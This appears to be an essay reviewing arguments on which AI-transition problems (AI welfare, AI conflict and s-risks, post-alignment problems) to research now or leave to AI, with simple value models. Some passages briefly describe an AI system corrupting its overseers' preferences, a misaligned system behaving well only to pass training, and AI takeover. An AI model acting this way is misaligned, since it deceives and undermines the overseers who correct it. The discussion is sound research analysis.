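Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos shows why it is difficult to decide who should have access. The company considered the model too dangerous to release to the public, and set up a programme, Glasswing, to strengthen important organisations' defences first. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* (2026) calls this a useful precedent but warns that it concentrates decision-making. Wider access would make it harder for a small group to keep the best advice to itself, but could give more people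 dangerous abilities.

Most of these cases are reasons to act early, but only some are reasons to do research early. A treaty needs negotiators and political support more than a complete theory of international bargaining. Early research is still valuable when someone needs the answer to a question before the opportunity closes, such as which terms a space treaty should contain. MacAskill and Moorhouse see limited value in preparing now for nanotechnology or for technology that reshapes people's preferences, since both will probably come late. They would still like at least a few people to become experts in them.

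### What people believe about digital minds when AI takes off

OscarD's case for postponing work on AI welfare assumes a "long reflection", in which people use superintelligence to think carefully before they settle their values. This may never happen. A small group or a partly aligned AI system might take over first and make its existing values permanent. Or groups with different ideas about how to treat digital minds might send out space probes without coordinating. In either case, what people and AI systems believed early on could affect how digital minds are treated for a very long time.

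OscarD considers both outcomes at least fairly likely and concludes that the prospect of a long reflection makes present work a few times less valuable, not hundreds of times less. A 60% to 80% chance that later reflection will make the work irrelevant would reduce the work's value by a factor of 2.5 to 5.

A future without a long reflection may also be much less valuable, which would make improving it less important. OscarD gives the example of a future worth 100 with good reflection and 5 without it. Making good reflection one percentage point more likely is then worth 0.95, while making the future without it 1% better is worth at most 0.05. But this assumes that the future without good reflection is still slightly good. If people settled space and mistreated vast numbers of digital minds, that future could be far worse than nothing, and reducing the harm would be worth much more.

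People who upload their minds to computers might solve part of the problem, because they would want protection for minds like their own. OscarD doubts that they would always extend that protection to AI systems, which they might regard as alien competitors.

OscarD would therefore postpone most of the hard technical and philosophical research and work now on strategy, field-building, and modest policies such as letting AI systems end conversations. Acting early is also risky, because people know so little about AI welfare that they could establish a bad norm by mistake. *Open strategic questions for digital minds* suggests that early work matters most if AI is partly aligned or if no single power is in control. A fully aligned, benevolent superintelligence in sole control could handle the problem itself, and nothing people had done would matter after a fully misaligned takeover.

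### Why aligned AI systems might still fight

DiGiovanni's post *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* gives a reason to doubt that alignment would be enough to prevent conflict. An AI system's behaviour in a conflict depends on its decision theory and its priors (what it believes before it sees any evidence) as well as its values.

Suppose two AI systems are dividing resources worth 100, each on behalf of its own country. Each side would lose 20 by going to war, and the winner would take all the resources. If both systems put their chance of winning at 50%, each expects a war to be worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, so any split that gives both sides more than 30 is better than fighting. But if each puts its own chance at 85%, each expects 65 from a war, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much.

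Both systems share their countries' goals, and neither has made an arithmetic error. At least one has badly mistaken beliefs, but there may be no record of earlier wars between superintelligences to correct them. A system's decision theory can cause similar trouble, because it affects how the system responds to threats and whether it commits to a demand before hearing the other side's. If each irrevocably commits to getting at least 60, they can't make a deal even if they later understand each other perfectly.

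DiGiovanni describes these tendencies as path-dependent, so early steps in an AI system's development may determine which ones it ends up with. More intelligence might not correct them, because the system would use its existing decision theory and priors to judge whether they needed correcting.

In *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022) consider "intent-aligned" systems, which try to do what their human overseers want. They ask when such a system could start a conflict that its overseer would not have endorsed on reflection at the time of deployment. For this to happen, the system must either lack a skill it needs to cooperate or misunderstand what its overseer wants in a conflict, and consulting the overseer must fail to prevent the mistake.

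Consultation is a strong safeguard because an intent-aligned system should ask its overseers before doing anything as irreversible as starting a war. But Clifton and colleagues describe ways it could fail. Developers may already have committed to a design that can't credibly reveal private information or make binding promises. The AI systems may have unintentionally corrupted the overseers' preferences, so they approve a war they would once have rejected. Or a catastrophe may have left the overseers unable to stop a system that has misunderstood them.

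Clifton and colleagues accept that aligned assistants could later do much of the research on preventing conflict. They would therefore prioritize research on how to use those assistants and postpone questions that can wait. One product might be a manual for overseers on how to train AI systems to avoid failures of cooperation. It might include advice to prevent some kinds of reasoning altogether, such as reasoning about distant superintelligences. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* also include research on how to get useful strategic work out of future AI assistants.

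Clifton and colleagues also question the other half of the argument for waiting, that nothing will help if alignment fails. If developers train two AI systems together and repeatedly keep the one with the higher score, a system can win by lowering its rival's score, so training may favour spite. Developers can remove this incentive without knowing what goals the systems will end up with, but they have to do so before a misaligned system learns to behave well just to get through training. Steering a misaligned system's behaviour in any particular direction would still be hard, and alignment research may be a better way to reduce conflict. But if early training can make even a misaligned system less spiteful, some s-risk research is useful in the cases where people can't leave it to aligned AI.

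### Whether direct research can solve these problems

Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, agrees that AI companies are mostly ignoring these problems, but doesn't conclude that people should study them directly. Dickens argues that there won't be time if AI transforms the world within a decade, and that some of the problems resemble philosophical questions on which people have made little progress in 300 years. Dickens lists eight problems, including misuse, AI welfare and s-risks from conflict, and failing to solve just one could be catastrophic. If people had an independent 50% chance of solving each, they would have a 0.4% chance of solving them all. Even at 90% each, the chance would be only 43%.

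In the basic model, direct human research is worth *h*(1 − *a*)*V*. People who want to leave research to AI argue that *a*, the chance that AI succeeds, is high. Dickens argues that *h*, the chance that people succeed, is low. Either would make direct research less valuable, but a low *h* is no reason to expect AI to solve the problem.

Dickens considers four alternatives to direct research:

- Look for approaches that would help with all the problems at once. This soon gives diminishing returns, because people eventually have to choose a plan and follow it.
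- Pause frontier AI development. Companies almost certainly won't solve these problems on their present course, but most people don't care about AI welfare or wild animals either, so the extra time might not help.
- Build human-level AI and use it to solve the problems before building superintelligence. This probably also requires a pause, because AI will be better at AI research than at philosophy and could become superintelligent before the philosophy is finished.
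- Steer superintelligence towards solving the problems itself. Developers would have to train it on philosophy that they can't grade well, and then get it to act on its conclusions. Most moral philosophers already agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues.

Dickens tentatively prefers a pause, despite doubting that people could achieve one. A reader who researches inequality and the concentration of power could see some practical ways to work on that problem, but had no idea how to help bring about a global pause. Direct research might be the better choice for this reader even if Dickens is right about the field as a whole.

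Another commenter replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem that people can solve, and that a very powerful system would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will lack the ability, but it doesn't show that AI will get good at philosophy early enough, or that anyone will act on what it finds. The commenter agreed that it is important to make sure people use AI for these problems.

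Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, doubts that leaders will know what to ask. *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* argues that they are unlikely to deploy an AI system while they can see that an important problem is unsolved, but may well deploy it despite a problem they can't see or understand. Solving the visible problems could then do harm by bringing deployment forward. *Problems I’ve Tried to Legibilize* suggests that future AI advisers might explain the hidden problems. But many of these are philosophical, so the advisers would have to be good at philosophy before leaders made the important decisions. People can still usefully identify such problems now, even if they can't solve them, because no one will assign AI researchers to a problem that hasn't been noticed.

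### How the discounts compare

Suppose there is a 70% chance that AI would do the necessary alignment research and a 90% chance that it would do the necessary s-risk research. Human work then keeps 30% of its value in alignment and 10% in s-risks, a threefold difference.

This comparison may be misleading. If aligned AI is supposed to do the s-risk research, the chance that it does so can't exceed the chance that AI is aligned. Suppose that AI is aligned with probability 0.7, and that 0.9 is the chance that it does the s-risk research if it is aligned. Let *u* be how useful human s-risk research is if AI is misaligned, compared with its usefulness if AI is aligned and nobody else has done the research. The value left is:

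0.7 × (1 − 0.9) + 0.3 × *u*

| Usefulness if AI is misaligned (*u*) | S-risk research: value left | Alignment research: value left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 30% |
| 10% | 10% | 30% |
| 50% | 22% | 30% |
| 100% | 37% | 30% |

Whether alignment research or s-risk research keeps more of its value depends heavily on how much people can influence a misaligned AI system's behavior in a conflict. If they can't influence it, alignment research keeps more than four times as much of its value as s-risk research does. If they can influence it about as well as they could an aligned system, s-risk research keeps slightly more. The difficulties that Clifton and colleagues describe suggest a fairly low *u*, which fits DiGiovanni's concession that alignment work probably makes a larger difference to misalignment risk than s-risk work makes to s-risks.

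Commenting on the Forethought memo, Ord argued that such discounts should influence what people work on but not rule anything out. Ord doubted that anyone could often be more than 90% sure that AI would do vastly more work on a topic in time, because outside researchers might lack access to the best systems, the answer might be needed earlier than expected, or AI might get good at engineering long before it gets good at philosophy.

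One of the memo's writers was more confident, and compared the question to space strategy. Before the industrial revolution, people could reasonably have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space before anyone went to the Moon. The writer also thought a researcher should ask how much they could achieve in cases where AI help doesn't arrive, instead of subtracting a percentage. If help doesn't arrive because a dictator controls the AI, for instance, a paper on fair treaties may not achieve much.

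The number of people already working on a problem can matter more than the discount. Ord used the common assumption that each extra researcher adds less as a field grows, in proportion to its size:

value of one more researcher ∝ (1 − *a*) / number of researchers

Suppose 600 people work on alignment and 30 on s-risks, and the two problems are equally important and equally tractable. If human research retains 30% of its value in alignment and 10% in s-risks, one more s-risk researcher would be worth nearly seven times as much as one more alignment researcher. The best division of the 630 people would be three to one, with roughly 470 on alignment and 160 on s-risks. If alignment were seven times as important, an extra researcher would be worth about the same in either field at the original staffing of 600 and 30.
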